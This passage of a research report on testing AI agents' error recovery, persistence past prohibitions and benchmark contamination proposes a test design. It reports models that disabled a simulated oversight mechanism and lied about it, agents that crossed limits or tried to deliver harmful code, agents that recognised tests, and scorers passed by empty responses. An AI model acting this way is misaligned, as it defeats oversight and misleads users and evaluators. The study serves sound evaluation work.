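Lim and colleagues tested seven phone agents that were more similar in ability, and all of them took over the same failed runs. The rank correlation between clean-start success and recovery after an error is only 0.32, but it rises to 0.77 without FinalRun, which did well from a clean start and badly in takeovers. Neither study has enough agents to settle the question.

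Training experiments provide better evidence that one of the two abilities can improve without the other. When Hu and colleagues trained a small model on successful runs, its clean-start success rose by half but its recovery rate didn't change. Training on recovery raised both. A sceptic can fairly object that this second result suggests ordinary scores already reflect better recovery.

A strong correlation would also raise doubts about what a recovery test measures. Uuk and colleagues discuss a similar problem with a benchmark for situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. Scores on the benchmark correlated moderately with scores on a general knowledge test, so it may partly measure general ability. If recovery and clean-start success really correlated at 0.89 among models of similar strength, the problem would be worse for a recovery test.

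### Whether tests of whole tasks already cover it

A simpler objection to a separate measure is that a test of the whole task already includes recovery, because an agent that completes a long task has dealt with whatever went wrong along the way. This is exactly right in the simple model of errors and repairs, where only unrepaired errors affect the result.

Equal test scores can mislead when the real activity has more obstacles than the test. The two agents with equal scores both complete 30% of 300-step tasks, but one repairs 80% of its errors while the other makes fewer errors and repairs none. If they were running a fraud in which closed accounts and suspicious victims added an obstacle on another 2% of steps, the first agent would succeed 9% of the time, assuming it overcame these obstacles as often as it repairs its own errors. The second would succeed less than 0.1% of the time. Over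 ten independent attempts, the first would have a 61% chance of succeeding at least once, and the second less than a 1% chance.

Where testers can put the closed accounts and suspicious victims into the test, doing so is better than measuring recovery separately, because it measures the dangerous activity itself. But this is difficult and sometimes unethical. The 2023 proposal skipped bot detection in one of its basic tasks, and METR cited legal and ethical limits among the reasons why realistic tasks are hard to build. None of the 19 studies that Uuk and colleagues reviewed provided strong evidence about real-world behaviour. They suspect that responsible researchers may never be able to get such evidence for the most dangerous abilities.

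A recovery test on harmless tasks could fill part of this gap if the skill carries over, which it may not. An agent that is good at correcting spreadsheet formulas won't necessarily be able to recover when a bank freezes its account.

Tests of whole tasks can also miss a skill that an agent has but rarely uses. Bang and colleagues compared how agents responded to an error with and without instructions to restore the earlier state. The agents restored it far more often when told to. Without the instructions, their written reasoning showed little sign that they were trying to.

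This matters because METR judges elicitation by whether another team could quickly and predictably improve the model's performance. In Hu and colleagues' study, one round of recovery training raised a small model's clean-start success on both MyPCBench and Odysseys, a test of long web tasks. On Odysseys, it rose from 24.1% to 34.9%. A safety tester who evaluated the model only before this training would have underestimated what it could soon do.

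Still, this training result doesn't prove that leading models have a large untapped ability to recover from errors, because the trained model was small and started from a very low level. When Bang and colleagues had agents restore earlier states during OSWorld tasks, two of their four models improved only slightly and the other two got worse. The training result does suggest that a thorough capability test should include at least one serious attempt to improve recovery.

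Testers can easily leave out such steps. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as taking the best of several attempts, though it thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models.

### A skill that every useful agent needs

Unlike most dangerous capabilities, recovery is something customers want. An assistant that notices it has booked the wrong date and corrects all the records is a better product, and its high recovery score doesn't suggest that it could harm anyone. A rule requiring strong safeguards above a certain level of recovery would force developers to heavily restrict ordinary office assistants.

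Programming and biology are also useful to millions of people, so frameworks tie their thresholds to a harm. Anthropic's first threshold, for example, covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. Recovery alone causes no comparable harm. This is a good argument against a recovery threshold, but not against measuring recovery as one part of a dangerous activity.

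Developers can also train on a published recovery test. Makers of web agents would like a higher recovery score, whereas few companies would advertise a higher score on a bioweapons test. Hu and colleagues have already built a test and a training set around the same format. Bang and colleagues suggest that their recovery scenarios could help developers improve training methods, but also acknowledge that more capable agents could be misused for harmful automation.

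A safety test could help spread the skill it was meant to measure. This effect is probably small, because developers have strong commercial reasons to improve recovery anyway. The more serious problem is that the test's scores will gradually come to reflect practice on similar cases.

But commercial pressure is also a reason to measure recovery, because developers will keep working on it and modest gains can have large effects. In the simple model, raising the share of repaired errors from 80% to 95% lets an agent complete tasks four times as long. A test of whole tasks would show that jump only after it had happened. A tester who already knew that most of a model's failures came from errors it could nearly repair would have some warning.

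### The test that would decide it

The strongest case for a separate measure would be evidence that recovery rates predict success on long hazardous tasks better than clean-start success alone does.

To find out, a researcher would need three numbers for each model $i$: its clean-start success $C_i$ on ordinary tasks, its recovery rate $R_i$, and its success $Y_i$ on long hazardous tasks in a safe simulation. The researcher would fit two prediction rules to some of the models,

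$$\hat{Y}_i = f(C_i) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \hat{Y}_i = g(C_i, R_i),$$

and compare their errors on the models left out. If the rule that includes recovery is clearly more accurate, recovery adds something that ordinary scores miss. If it isn't, recovery might still help to explain why a model failed, but it wouldn't help to forecast danger.

Hu and colleagues don't answer this question, because their tasks are personal errands and office work. Bang and colleagues don't either, because they used standard desktop benchmarks. Their results make it plausible that recovery adds information but don't establish it.

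If clean-start success and recovery had a Pearson correlation of 0.89, a study would need nearly five times as many models to estimate the separate effect of recovery as it would if the two were uncorrelated ($1/(1-0.89^2) \approx 4.8$). Six models would be far too few. A more efficient study would choose models with similar clean-start scores, or train two versions of one model until they matched on ordinary tasks but differed in recovery.

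The choice of hazardous task could also determine the result. AISI's simulated attack on a company network has 32 steps and no defenders. If little goes wrong there beyond the agent's own mistakes, clean-start success might predict the outcome well enough, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that recovery never matters. The simulation would need accounts that get closed and access that gets withdrawn, as in a real operation. The researcher should also compare recovery from visible obstacles and recovery from hidden mistakes separately, since the first may matter much more for an attack and the second for a long fraud that depends on accurate records.

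### A threshold, a diagnostic or no separate measure

A separate threshold would require developers to add safeguards once a model's recovery rate passed a fixed level. This is attractive because outsiders could check it. But nobody knows what the level should be, and the rate depends heavily on which errors the tester chooses. Claude Opus 4.8 recovered from 29% of its errors when it took over immediately after the error and from none when it took over 25 steps later, so it could fall on either side of a 20% threshold.

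The measurement is also too imprecise. GPT 5.5 failed only 27 of the 184 tasks consistently enough for Hu and colleagues to use, which gave them 69 takeover states. The 95% confidence interval around its recovery rate of 21.7% is about 14% to 33%, and the true uncertainty is larger because many of the states come from the same runs. Under METR's protocol, testers who want to be 95% confident that a model is below a threshold must repeat the tests until the whole interval lies below it. Repeating takeovers of the same 27 failures would only partly reduce this uncertainty. Stronger models will fail even fewer of these tasks, so the problem will get worse unless testers keep finding harder ones.

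A diagnostic would have no fixed trigger. Testers would report recovery alongside their existing autonomy and cyber evaluation results to help explain why a model failed. Suppose a developer argues that its model is safe because it can't complete a long simulated attack. If the model succeeds once someone points out its mistake, a better harness or a little training might remove the limitation. If it fails even when it knows exactly what went wrong, the developer's argument is stronger. Most of the leading models' takeovers in Hu and colleagues' tests failed in this second way.

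This would fit Anthropic's current approach, which relies on arguments about safety and leaves open which tests should support them. It would also be fairly cheap. Hu and colleagues built both a training set and a test using about $20,000 of access to commercial models, ten annotators, and up to 256 graphics processors. METR designed its full autonomy protocol for a budget of a few million dollars.

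Not tracking recovery and persistence separately would save effort and avoid giving developers another target. This would be reasonable if the main tests were long, contained realistic obstacles and used strong elicitation. But a developer that relies on a model's failures as evidence of safety needs to know how easily those failures could turn into successes, which a single success rate can't measure.

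On present evidence, the diagnostic is the best of the three options. A threshold would require more precision than the tests have, and leaving recovery out would discard information that developers can collect with modest effort. A clear result from the prediction study could shift the choice to either alternative.

### Measuring persistence past limits as a propensity

These doubts about recovery don't apply to persistence past limits, which is a separate hazard. Customers don't want agents to get better at ignoring prohibitions. Tests of task completion don't reliably reveal this behavior, because an agent can break a rule whether it completes the task or fails.

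Persistence past limits also doesn't follow from general skill. In AISI's simulated security exercises, Claude Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to outsiders in 60% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 never did, although both are advanced models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats loss of control as requiring sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and an environment that gives the system the opportunity. Recovery falls under capabilities and persistence past limits under propensity.

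Recovery and persistence need different tests. A tester measuring how well an agent can recover should encourage it to keep trying, but that encouragement would distort a test of whether the agent stops when it should. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models that, when told to achieve a goal "at all costs", disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. This is useful evidence of what the models could do, but much weaker evidence of how they would behave with an ordinary instruction.

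The right response to a bad result differs too. A dangerous capability may call for better protection against model theft and limits on who can use the model, since a criminal could direct it to do harm however it behaves by default. If an agent fails to stop, the developer can change its training, give it fewer permissions or have a monitor block its actions. A new version may behave quite differently, so developers would need to repeat the test for each release.

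Safety frameworks already have some room for tracking recovery and persistence separately. Anthropic plans to describe both the capabilities and the propensities of its models in its risk reports. It also expects the safety case for misaligned systems to include evidence that models lack the propensity to "deceive, manipulate, or sabotage users". Persistence past limits would be worth adding to that list, because an agent that breaks into an outside company's database to finish its task may not have deceived or sabotaged its user.

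One measurement per model won't be enough, because the harness can change the result. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) examines agents whose harness condenses their history to save memory. The agents could have completed their legitimate tasks within their limits, but they broke those limits when the condensed history left them out. Restoring the limits eliminated the violations. A developer could therefore find no violations in a short test and still release a product that breaks the same rules once its history is condensed.

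## How recovery tests become contaminated

A recovery test is contaminated when a model has encountered its tasks, answers, websites or types of fault before or during the test, so that the model's score overstates its ability. This can happen without anyone cheating. For example, *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested how 13 open models respond to failed tool calls, and its test cases, scripts and raw outputs are publicly archived. Archiving them is good scientific practice, but later models may train on all of them.

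### Tasks and answers in the training data

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model scored 99.79% on a 2025 high-school mathematics competition without tools, but Anthropic suspects that contamination inflated the result.

Prior knowledge also affects tests of web search. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines BrowseComp, a set of questions meant to require long searches. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions within four attempts without any tools. Some of the answers may have been in its training data, but a model with wide general knowledge can also guess well.

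The researchers then gave the model a search tool but removed every document that supported the right answer. Its score fell to 8.0%, far below what it had achieved from memory. After a failed search, agents often just rephrased the query. A good score on the original questions could therefore hide a poor response to failure.

The evidence is less direct for computer use. In Computer Agent Arena, Wang and colleagues sorted 1,000 user-written tasks by whether they resembled those in OSWorld, and UI-TARS-1.5 ranked higher on the similar tasks than on the rest. Its developers may have trained it on tasks like these, or it may be better at that kind of work.

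### Answers found during the test

An agent with internet access can find a test's answers while taking it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this with medical questions in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. In the mildest cases, the agent's search returned addresses of pages about the test. In more serious ones, the agent opened a page that contained the question, sometimes with the answer. On MedMCQA, an older set of exam questions, Tongyi Deep Research found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions online.

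The effect on overall scores was much smaller, at most 4%, probably because the agent could have answered many of those questions anyway. Anthropic's corrections to its BrowseComp results support this. An improved detector flagged 11 questions that a group of Claude Opus 4.6 agents had solved in an unintended way. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the questions, the agents still solved eight, so the overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. The weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved only five of its 11 flagged questions when Anthropic reran them. Counting leaked answers therefore exaggerates how much they raised the score, by an amount that depends on the model.

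In a recovery test, a list of the faults and their fixes is the equivalent of a leaked answer. Searching for an unfamiliar error message is a normal part of recovery, so a tester may want to allow it, but the search contaminates the test if it leads to the test's own files.

A recovery test can become contaminated even when it runs on the tester's own servers. In *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026), agents working on a self-hosted forum left it for the public internet on 1.05% to 2.13% of their steps.

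### Practice on the same websites

WebArena's websites are public, so developers can study them and adapt their agents. *Surfer 2* (2025) describes an agent with special starting prompts for different categories of WebArena tasks. According to Anthropic, many of the top systems use prompts for specific websites, whereas Opus 4.6 received only general ones. Like training on the test sites, specialized prompts can raise a score without making the agent any better on unfamiliar sites.

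Written instructions may help only a little. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) gave GPT 5.5 procedures for 143 of the 165 tasks in a smaller version of WebArena. With a limit of 15 steps, it completed 56 of those tasks with the procedures and 53 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It completed five of the other 22 tasks in both conditions.

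Training on the sites seems to matter more. In TimeWarp, a small model trained on five designs of the same websites gained about 5 percentage points more on those designs than on an unseen sixth. The difference is a rough estimate of how much it helps to know the exact pages, although the sixth design may also have had less room for improvement.

### Practice on the same kinds of fault

The most serious way to contaminate a recovery test is to train the model on faults from the same source as the test. Kara and colleagues trained a model on the faults that their own proxy produces, but Hu and colleagues' recovery training shows more clearly how hard such results are to interpret.

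The model practised on different tasks from those in the test, but with the same format and delays. The same six models produced the failed runs for both practice and the test, so the trained model could learn how those six tend to fail.

Some of the improvement must be real skill, because the trained model also did better from clean starts. Hu and colleagues tested it on failures from two other models, Kimi-K3 and EvoCUA-32B, but both had supplied failures for the training data, so these tests don't show how much of the improvement was familiarity. A better check would use failed runs from a model that had contributed nothing to the training, with different delays.

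### Remembering a repair without diagnosing the fault

A model that has practised on a fault many times can fix it without working out what went wrong. For example, if a test website returns a server error that always disappears after a reload, a model that has learned to reload whenever it sees this message will pass every time. It may also reload on a real site where the error comes from an invalid date in the form, which reloading won't fix.

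Let $m$ be the share of the test's faults for which the model remembers a working repair, and $d$ the share of the remaining faults that it diagnoses and fixes. Its recovery score is then

$$R = m + (1-m)d.$$

A model that remembers the repairs for half of the faults in a test and can diagnose 30% of the rest scores 65%, the same as a model that remembers none but can diagnose 65%. On faults that are new to both models, the first would score 30% and the second 65%.

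*Sentry* (2026) describes a ready-made response used in the wrong situation. An agent shopped in WebShop, a simulated online shop, while a monitor issued a fixed warning whenever the agent seemed stuck. In one task, the warning helped the agent stop repeating its searches. In another, the agent had correctly selected the product's options, but the page didn't visibly change, so the same warning appeared. The agent then left the page and bought the product without those options. Here the monitor supplied the response, but a model that had learned it in training could make the same mistake.

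Visible faults are probably the easiest to memorise. Woo and colleagues had their software add a note telling the model whether to retry a failed call, change it or stop. On visible errors in a test called ToolMaze, the note raised success by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. Woo and colleagues point out that this measures whether the model follows guidance, not whether it can diagnose the fault unaided.

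The note made no measurable difference on a second test, which included silently corrupted data, although that test had only 24 tasks. A memorised rule helps an agent in much the same way as the note, so contamination probably inflates scores most on faults with clear error messages. An agent usually has to compare details of the particular task to notice a silent fault, and a general rule can't supply those details.

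### Mistakes left in the history on purpose

Mistakes in a takeover test's history can mislead the agent. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) calls this effect "context pollution" and gives examples, some from GPT-5.2, in which errors in a model's earlier answers carried over into later ones.

Context pollution usually lowers an agent's score by making recovery harder, whereas contamination makes the agent look better than it is. Removing the polluted history might help an ordinary user, but in a takeover test it would also remove evidence the agent needs to find the mistake. The same history can contaminate later tests if the tester publishes it with the mistake labelled and a later model trains on it.

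### Recognising the test

An agent that recognises a test may behave differently even if it has never seen the answers. It may behave worse, as two newer Claude models perhaps did in Anthropic's rebuilt versions of the 2026 incidents, or it may behave better. Either way, the result is a poor guide to how it would behave in ordinary use.

In a takeover test, recognition can also help the agent complete the task. Every run contains a mistake, so an agent that recognises the format has a reason to look for one. In effect, it gets Hu and colleagues' general warning even in runs meant to include no hint.

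### Passing without doing the task

A faulty scoring program can inflate results even if the model has never seen the test. The problem gets worse if developers also use that program in training, because the model can then learn to exploit its faults. Gan and colleagues note that developers of web agents commonly measure improvements with the same automatic signals they used during development.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) audited ten tests of AI agents and found scoring flaws in seven. On the airline customer-service tasks in τ-bench, one of the ten, an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38%, slightly more than an agent built on GPT-4o. Some of the requests were impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the scorer counted doing nothing as a correct refusal. A test of whether agents stop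 when they should has the same weakness if it includes no solvable tasks, because an agent that does nothing can pass.

An agent can also get credit for work left over from an earlier run. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* reports six successes that depended on changes already present on the test site. Removing these successes changed one of the study's conclusions. The risk is greater in a takeover test, because the agent always inherits a partly finished task.

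Scorers also reject correct work. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. In 10.7% the agent had completed the task, and in another 4.7% the task was broken. If a tester built a takeover test from such runs without checking them, about one in ten runs would contain no failure to repair. Hu and colleagues avoided this by having people review each run.

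A scorer can both credit failed attempts and miss successful ones, and audits of WebArena have reported errors in both directions. Zhu and colleagues found that it overstated success by 5.2%, while Gan and colleagues found that its scorer missed between 5.45 and 8.49 percentage points of real success on the smaller version. Gan and colleagues reviewed only recorded failures, so their corrections could only raise the score.

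### Private, fresh and generated tests

Keeping the tasks private reduces the chance that they appear in training data or search results, but outsiders then can't check the scorer for flaws like the one in τ-bench. A tester who uses a commercial model through its developer's servers also sends the tasks to that developer. Dong and colleagues warn that evaluation logs may later be used for training.

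People who publish a test can add a marker string, a unique piece of text that lets model developers find the test files and remove them from their training data. This works only if developers look for the string and every copy still contains it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues note that medical exam questions circulate on forums and exam-preparation sites, where people would probably copy the question without the marker. A screenshot of a test website may not include it either.

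Testers use blocklists and review the agent's searches to limit leaks during the test. For a question set called Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked certain pages, had another model review every transcript and checked the flagged ones by hand. An improved detector later found three more cases. Wang, Zhang and colleagues' detector caught 83.3% of the leaked answers in one set that people had checked.

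New questions avoid known leaks for a while. LiveBrowseComp contains 335 questions that depend on facts from the 90 days before its construction. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, the models scored 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, and their ranking changed. People needed about as much effort for the new questions as for the old ones, so greater difficulty probably doesn't explain the drop. Contamination doesn't explain all of it either, because the models also lost the benefit of legitimate general knowledge. The new questions will lose their protection against leaks over time, and replacing them takes a lot of human checking.

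To avoid contamination, a recovery test needs new faults as well as new content. A booking website with new names and dates can still produce the same timeout, which the agent can fix in the same way as before.

A program can generate many new layouts and faults. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, proposes drawing layout changes at random and keeping the test materials in escrow so that others can repeat the test, but has not tried this on real agents. A model can still learn the program's patterns, because developers who know which changes the program can make can produce as many similar practice pages as they like.

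Withholding a family of faults from training is a stronger defence against remembered repairs. For example, researchers could train an agent on timeouts and server errors, then test it on records that contradict each other. They can be sure the family is new to the agent only if they control all of its training, and a commercial model has probably been trained on many discussions of every common fault. A lower score on the withheld family also doesn't prove that the model relied on memory, because those faults may be harder. Once the researchers publish the test, other developers can train on that family too.

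None of these measures prevents an agent from recognising a test, though more realistic websites may help. Anthropic also experimented with inhibiting Opus 4.6's internal representations of evaluation awareness, but this requires access to the model's internals, which most outside testers don't have.

### Live websites and closed copies

Live websites offer fresh content and may make an agent less likely to suspect a test, but testers can't control how the sites change. *Web$hell* (2026) used WebWalkerQA, a set of questions about real websites, and had to drop those whose pages had become inaccessible or no longer contained the answer, which left 420 questions. In their audit, Dong and colleagues attributed five of 23 recorded failures on AssistantBench, another test on the live web, to broken tasks. In one of these tasks, the agent met an error at one search engine and a CAPTCHA at another.

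Uncontrolled changes are a particular problem in a recovery test because the tester can't fairly compare how well two agents recover if only one meets a real outage. The live web may also contain the answers to the test. An agent that keeps resubmitting a form on a live site could send dozens of false bookings to a real office. Anthropic has suspended live access in its internal evaluations after similar problems.

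On a closed copy of a website, the tester can cause the same fault at the same moment for every agent, then reset the site. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes how WebArena-Verified improves on the original WebArena with audited tasks, consistent scoring and fixed versions of the data. Even a closed copy isn't perfectly repeatable. *Web$hell* had to leave out 23 of its 812 tasks because the required copy of Wikipedia was unavailable. Developers can also easily practise on a fixed public copy, and a model may learn to recognise it.

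Dong and colleagues recommend restricting agents on closed sites to an approved list of addresses, which would have stopped the forum agents from reaching the public internet. For live sites, they recommend dating the tasks and answers. This helps testers spot outdated questions, but it doesn't protect the sites' owners.

Closed copies of websites are better than live sites for most recovery tests because the tester needs to control the fault and let the agent make mistakes, including harmful ones. New layouts and withheld faults can reduce agents' familiarity with the copies, but a tester can't make it safe for an agent to misbehave on someone else's website. A small check on live sites, using only tasks that involve reading pages, can still help show whether agents that adapt well on the copies also do so on the real web.

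## A test design that separates recovery, persistence and prior exposure

A tester can tell recovery from persistence by giving an agent the same task several times and changing only the obstacle. One possible design, not yet a benchmark, would do this on closed copies of websites. Researchers have already used most of its parts, but on different tasks and models, so their results can't be combined into a profile of any one agent.

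| Part of the design | Who has used something similar | What the proposal adds |
|---|---|---|
| Matching runs with and without a fault | Sah and colleagues | A second clean run, to measure ordinary bad luck |
| Takeover of failures shared by all agents | Lim and colleagues, for phones | One failure per task, from a mix of models |
| Tasks with no permitted solution | Zhong and colleagues, for coding | The same tasks that the agent also attempts clean |
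| Hints and instructions to recover | Hu and colleagues, Bang and colleagues | An ordinary and a strongest setting for every recovery measure |
| Material kept out of development | Sah and colleagues, for whole workflows | Whole families of fault that nobody has published |

### Five runs and a takeover

The tester starts with 200 private tasks. One might be to book an appointment at a motor-vehicle office that has a main website and an older mobile site. For each task, the tester writes down in advance what the site's database should contain at the end, which routes the agent may use, and which limits it must not cross.

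Each agent attempts each task five times, and the site returns to its starting state between runs:

1. The first run is clean.
2. The second run is also clean.
3. In the third run, the tester injects a fault from a published family, such as a timeout.
4. In the fourth run, the fault comes from a family that the tester has never published.
5. In the fifth run, the tester closes every permitted route. The office refuses to book anyone with an unpaid fine, the user has one, and the agent has no permission to pay it.

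In the fifth run, the mobile site still accepts the booking. This keeps the forbidden route easy, so that evaluators don't mistake an agent's lack of skill for restraint.

The tester should trigger the fault at an event drawn at random for each task, such as the first time the agent presses "Confirm", so that every agent meets the same fault at the same stage. A random step number would not ensure this, because at step 12 one agent may still be filling in the form while a faster one has already submitted it. The draw should include faults before, during and after the moment when the site saves a change, because the agents that Sah and colleagues tested recovered at very different rates in these three cases.

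Finally, the tester collects one failed run per task from a mix of models, cuts each run off 0 to 25 steps after the error, and gives it to every agent under test.

### Six measures

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Clean-start success | Share of tasks completed in the first clean run |
| Success kept under faults | Of those completed tasks, the share that the agent also completes with a fault |
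| Recovery rate | Share of the shared failed states from which the agent completes the task |
| Needless retries | Repeats of an action after the agent has seen that it already worked or cannot work, per run |
| Correct stops | Share of closed-route runs in which the agent stops, crosses no limit and tells the user what blocked it |
| Limits crossed | Share of closed-route runs in which the agent attempts at least one forbidden action |

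The conditional recovery rate that Sah and colleagues use measures how often an agent that completes a task without faults still completes it with them. But agents often fail a task they have just completed, even without a fault. The GPT-5 results that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report for desktop tasks imply that after one success, another fault-free run would fail between 11% and 21% of the time. Without a second fault-free run, a tester would attribute all of those failures to the fault.

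Let $C_i$ and $C'_i$ be 1 if the agent completes task $i$ in the first and second clean runs, and let $F_i$ be 1 if it completes the task with a fault. The corrected figure is

$$\frac{\sum_i C_i F_i}{\sum_i C_i C'_i}.$$

Making the agent less random isn't a reliable alternative. Sah and colleagues used the same random seed for the runs in each pair, but they note that companies hosting commercial models don't guarantee identical output. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed the randomness from three smaller models' choice of words, two became more reliable and one less reliable.

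The clean and faulted runs should also look the same apart from the fault. When two of three runs had cosmetic differences, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 55.7% of tasks in all three runs, compared with 61.2% without those differences.

Many needless retries do no harm, so a tester should count duplicate bookings and payments separately from wasted clicks.

### An invented example

The figures below are invented. Two agents each complete 140 of 200 tasks from a clean start, and each repeats 126 of those 140 successes in the second clean run.

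| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-start success | 140 of 200 (70%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| Success kept, published faults | 126 of 140 (90%) | 66 of 140 (47%) |
| Success kept, withheld faults | 98 of 140 (70%) | 60 of 140 (43%) |
| Recovery rate | 60 of 200 (30%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| Needless retries per faulted run | 0.4 | 3.1 |
| Correct stops | 80 of 200 (40%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
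| Limits crossed | 90 of 200 (45%) | 4 of 200 (2%) |

The two agents would score equally on a test of ordinary tasks, but Agent A is much better at recovery. Across both kinds of fault, it keeps 80% of its successes (89% after the correction for bad luck), while Agent B keeps 45% (50% corrected). But Agent A also breaks a rule in nearly half of the runs in which it should stop.

Agent B makes more needless retries than Agent A but almost never crosses a limit. It may click a dead button several times and then report the problem. A developer who treated all persistence as dangerous would wrongly consider Agent B the riskier of the two.

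Combining the measures into one score would hide these differences between the agents. Both agents average 50% across success kept under faults, recovery rate and correct stops, because Agent A's skill at recovery offsets its failure to stop when it should.

Correct stops and crossed limits don't account for all 200 of either agent's runs. In the remaining 30 runs for Agent A and 16 for Agent B, the agent broke no rule but gave no proper explanation. It might have run out of steps or falsely told the user that the booking had gone through. The tester should report these false claims separately, since a user who believes one will turn up for an appointment that doesn't exist.

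### Why a model's own failures make a poor comparison

Many recovery tests start from each model's own failed runs. This is sensible for studying one model, but it distorts comparisons between models because a stronger model completes the easier tasks, so its failed runs come from harder ones.

Suppose two models are equally good at recovery, each recovering from 40% of its simple failures and 10% of its difficult ones. The weaker model has 30 simple and 20 difficult failures, so it recovers from 14 of 50, or 28%. The stronger model has only 5 simple failures and the same 20 difficult ones, so it recovers from 4 of 25, or 16%. The stronger model looks much worse at recovery even though its skill is the same.

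Hu and colleagues recognise this problem, noting that GPT 5.5's failures were harder than Claude Opus 4.8's. They used only tasks that a model failed in all three clean runs, which probably strengthens the effect. If attempts are independent, a model that completes a task half the time has a 12.5% chance of failing all three, while one that completes it a tenth of the time has a 73% chance. The rule therefore removes many near misses, which are probably the easiest failures to repair. They also chose the best-scoring failed run for each task, which works against this effect but doesn't restore the tasks that the rule removed.

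The share of successes an agent keeps under faults has the opposite bias, because it counts only tasks that the agent completed from a clean start, and for a weak agent these are the easy ones. A fair comparison uses tasks that both agents completed. Sah and colleagues compared two Llama models this way on ten workflows. The larger model kept 44.5% of its successes and the smaller one 54.2%, but the uncertainty was too large to tell which was better.

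Testing every agent on the same set of failures removes the first bias. This takes some technical work because models issue commands in different formats. Hu and colleagues convert each recorded step into a common format, then into the format of the agent that takes over.

The results still depend on whose failures the tester collects. The model that Hu and colleagues trained on recovery repaired between 10.3% and 14.9% of failed states, depending on which of three models had produced them. A tester should publish the mix of models and keep it fixed within a round of testing. An agent may also be unusually good or bad at spotting its own mistakes, so results on failures it produced itself belong in a separate row.

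### How many failures are enough

GPT 5.5 recovered in 15 of 69 states, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 33% if the states are independent. The 69 states come from 27 failures, so if all states from the same failure had the same outcome, the effective sample size would be 27 and the interval would widen to roughly 10% to 40%. Counting only the state immediately after each error, GPT 5.5 recovered in 7 of 27, with an interval of 13% to 45%.

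Intervals this wide can't separate most pairs of models. Suppose that one model's true recovery rate is 22% and another's is 32%. For a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent failures per model is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl(0.22 \times 0.78 + 0.32 \times 0.68\bigr)}{(0.32-0.22)^2} \approx 305.$$

At GPT 5.5's failure rate, a tester would need about 2,100 tasks to collect 305 failures, and even more for a better model.

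Shared failures help here too, because the tester can compare two agents state by state. If the agents have different outcomes on 20% of the states, about 155 shared states are enough to detect the same difference. McNemar's test, which Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues use to compare an agent's results under different conditions, suits this comparison. It ignores the states on which the agents did equally well and computes

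$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c},$$

where $b$ and $c$ are the numbers of states from which only one of the two agents recovered. Suppose that Agents A and B both recovered from 20 of the same states in the invented example. Agent A alone then recovered from 40 and Agent B alone from 10, so $\chi^2$ is 18, far above the 3.84 needed for significance. The 95% interval for the 15-point difference runs from about 8 to 22 points.

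Adding tasks reduces uncertainty in the results much more than running the same tasks again. Sah and colleagues ran 960 pairs of runs for each way of responding to a fault, but these covered only 12 workflows. Compared with simple retries, attaching unique labels to requests raised the share of success retained under faults by 10.7 points. Treating every run as independent would give an interval of about 6 to 16 points, but their reported interval, which accounts for the small number of workflows, is 0 to 24. The proposed design therefore takes one failed state from each of 200 tasks instead of six from each of 33.

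Even a very low rate of crossed limits can matter. If an agent crosses no limit in 200 runs, its true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. At that rate, a widely used product that met 100,000 such limits a day would cross 1,500 of them.

### Prompts, step budgets and memory

A tester should run the clean, faulted and takeover tests at two levels of elicitation. The ordinary level uses the product's own prompt and harness. The stronger level uses the best available harness, a larger budget and added instructions to check earlier work. A large gap in results suggests a developer could quickly raise the agent's recovery rate. For takeovers, the tester can also repeat the run with Hu and colleagues' detailed hint.

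The closed-route test measures propensity, so it should use only the ordinary level. The limit should appear in the user's instruction in some tasks and only on the website in others, so that the tester can compare the two.

The step budget has to leave room for repairs. In Hu and colleagues' analysis, running out of steps was the root cause of 12.7% of failures. A larger budget would help some of these agents but not all. EvoCUA-32B, for example, once waited 96 times in a row for a command that it had never managed to type. Testing at two budgets shows whether success is still rising at the higher one. Reports should also state the limit clearly. Hu and colleagues give it as 100 steps per run in their main text and 200 in an appendix, a difference that could noticeably affect recovery from an error that stays hidden for many steps.

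Repeating the 25-step takeovers with 40 screenshots in memory instead of 20 would also show how much of the drop in recovery comes from evidence the agent can no longer see.

### Checking the states, the scores and the tasks

A takeover test is fair only if every agent starts from the same state. Hu and colleagues switch off automatic updates and notifications, replay the failed run, and keep that run only if the result matches the recorded state. Repeating the replay catches unstable cases. An action sequence that works 80% of the time has a 51% chance of passing three replays in a row and an 11% chance of passing ten.

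Comparing databases is safer than comparing screenshots, and some test sites are built to allow it. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues) presents 1,800 task instances on websites that expose a machine-readable model of their state alongside the visible pages. A program can follow this model throughout a run, so it could also record an agent creating a duplicate booking and later deleting it.

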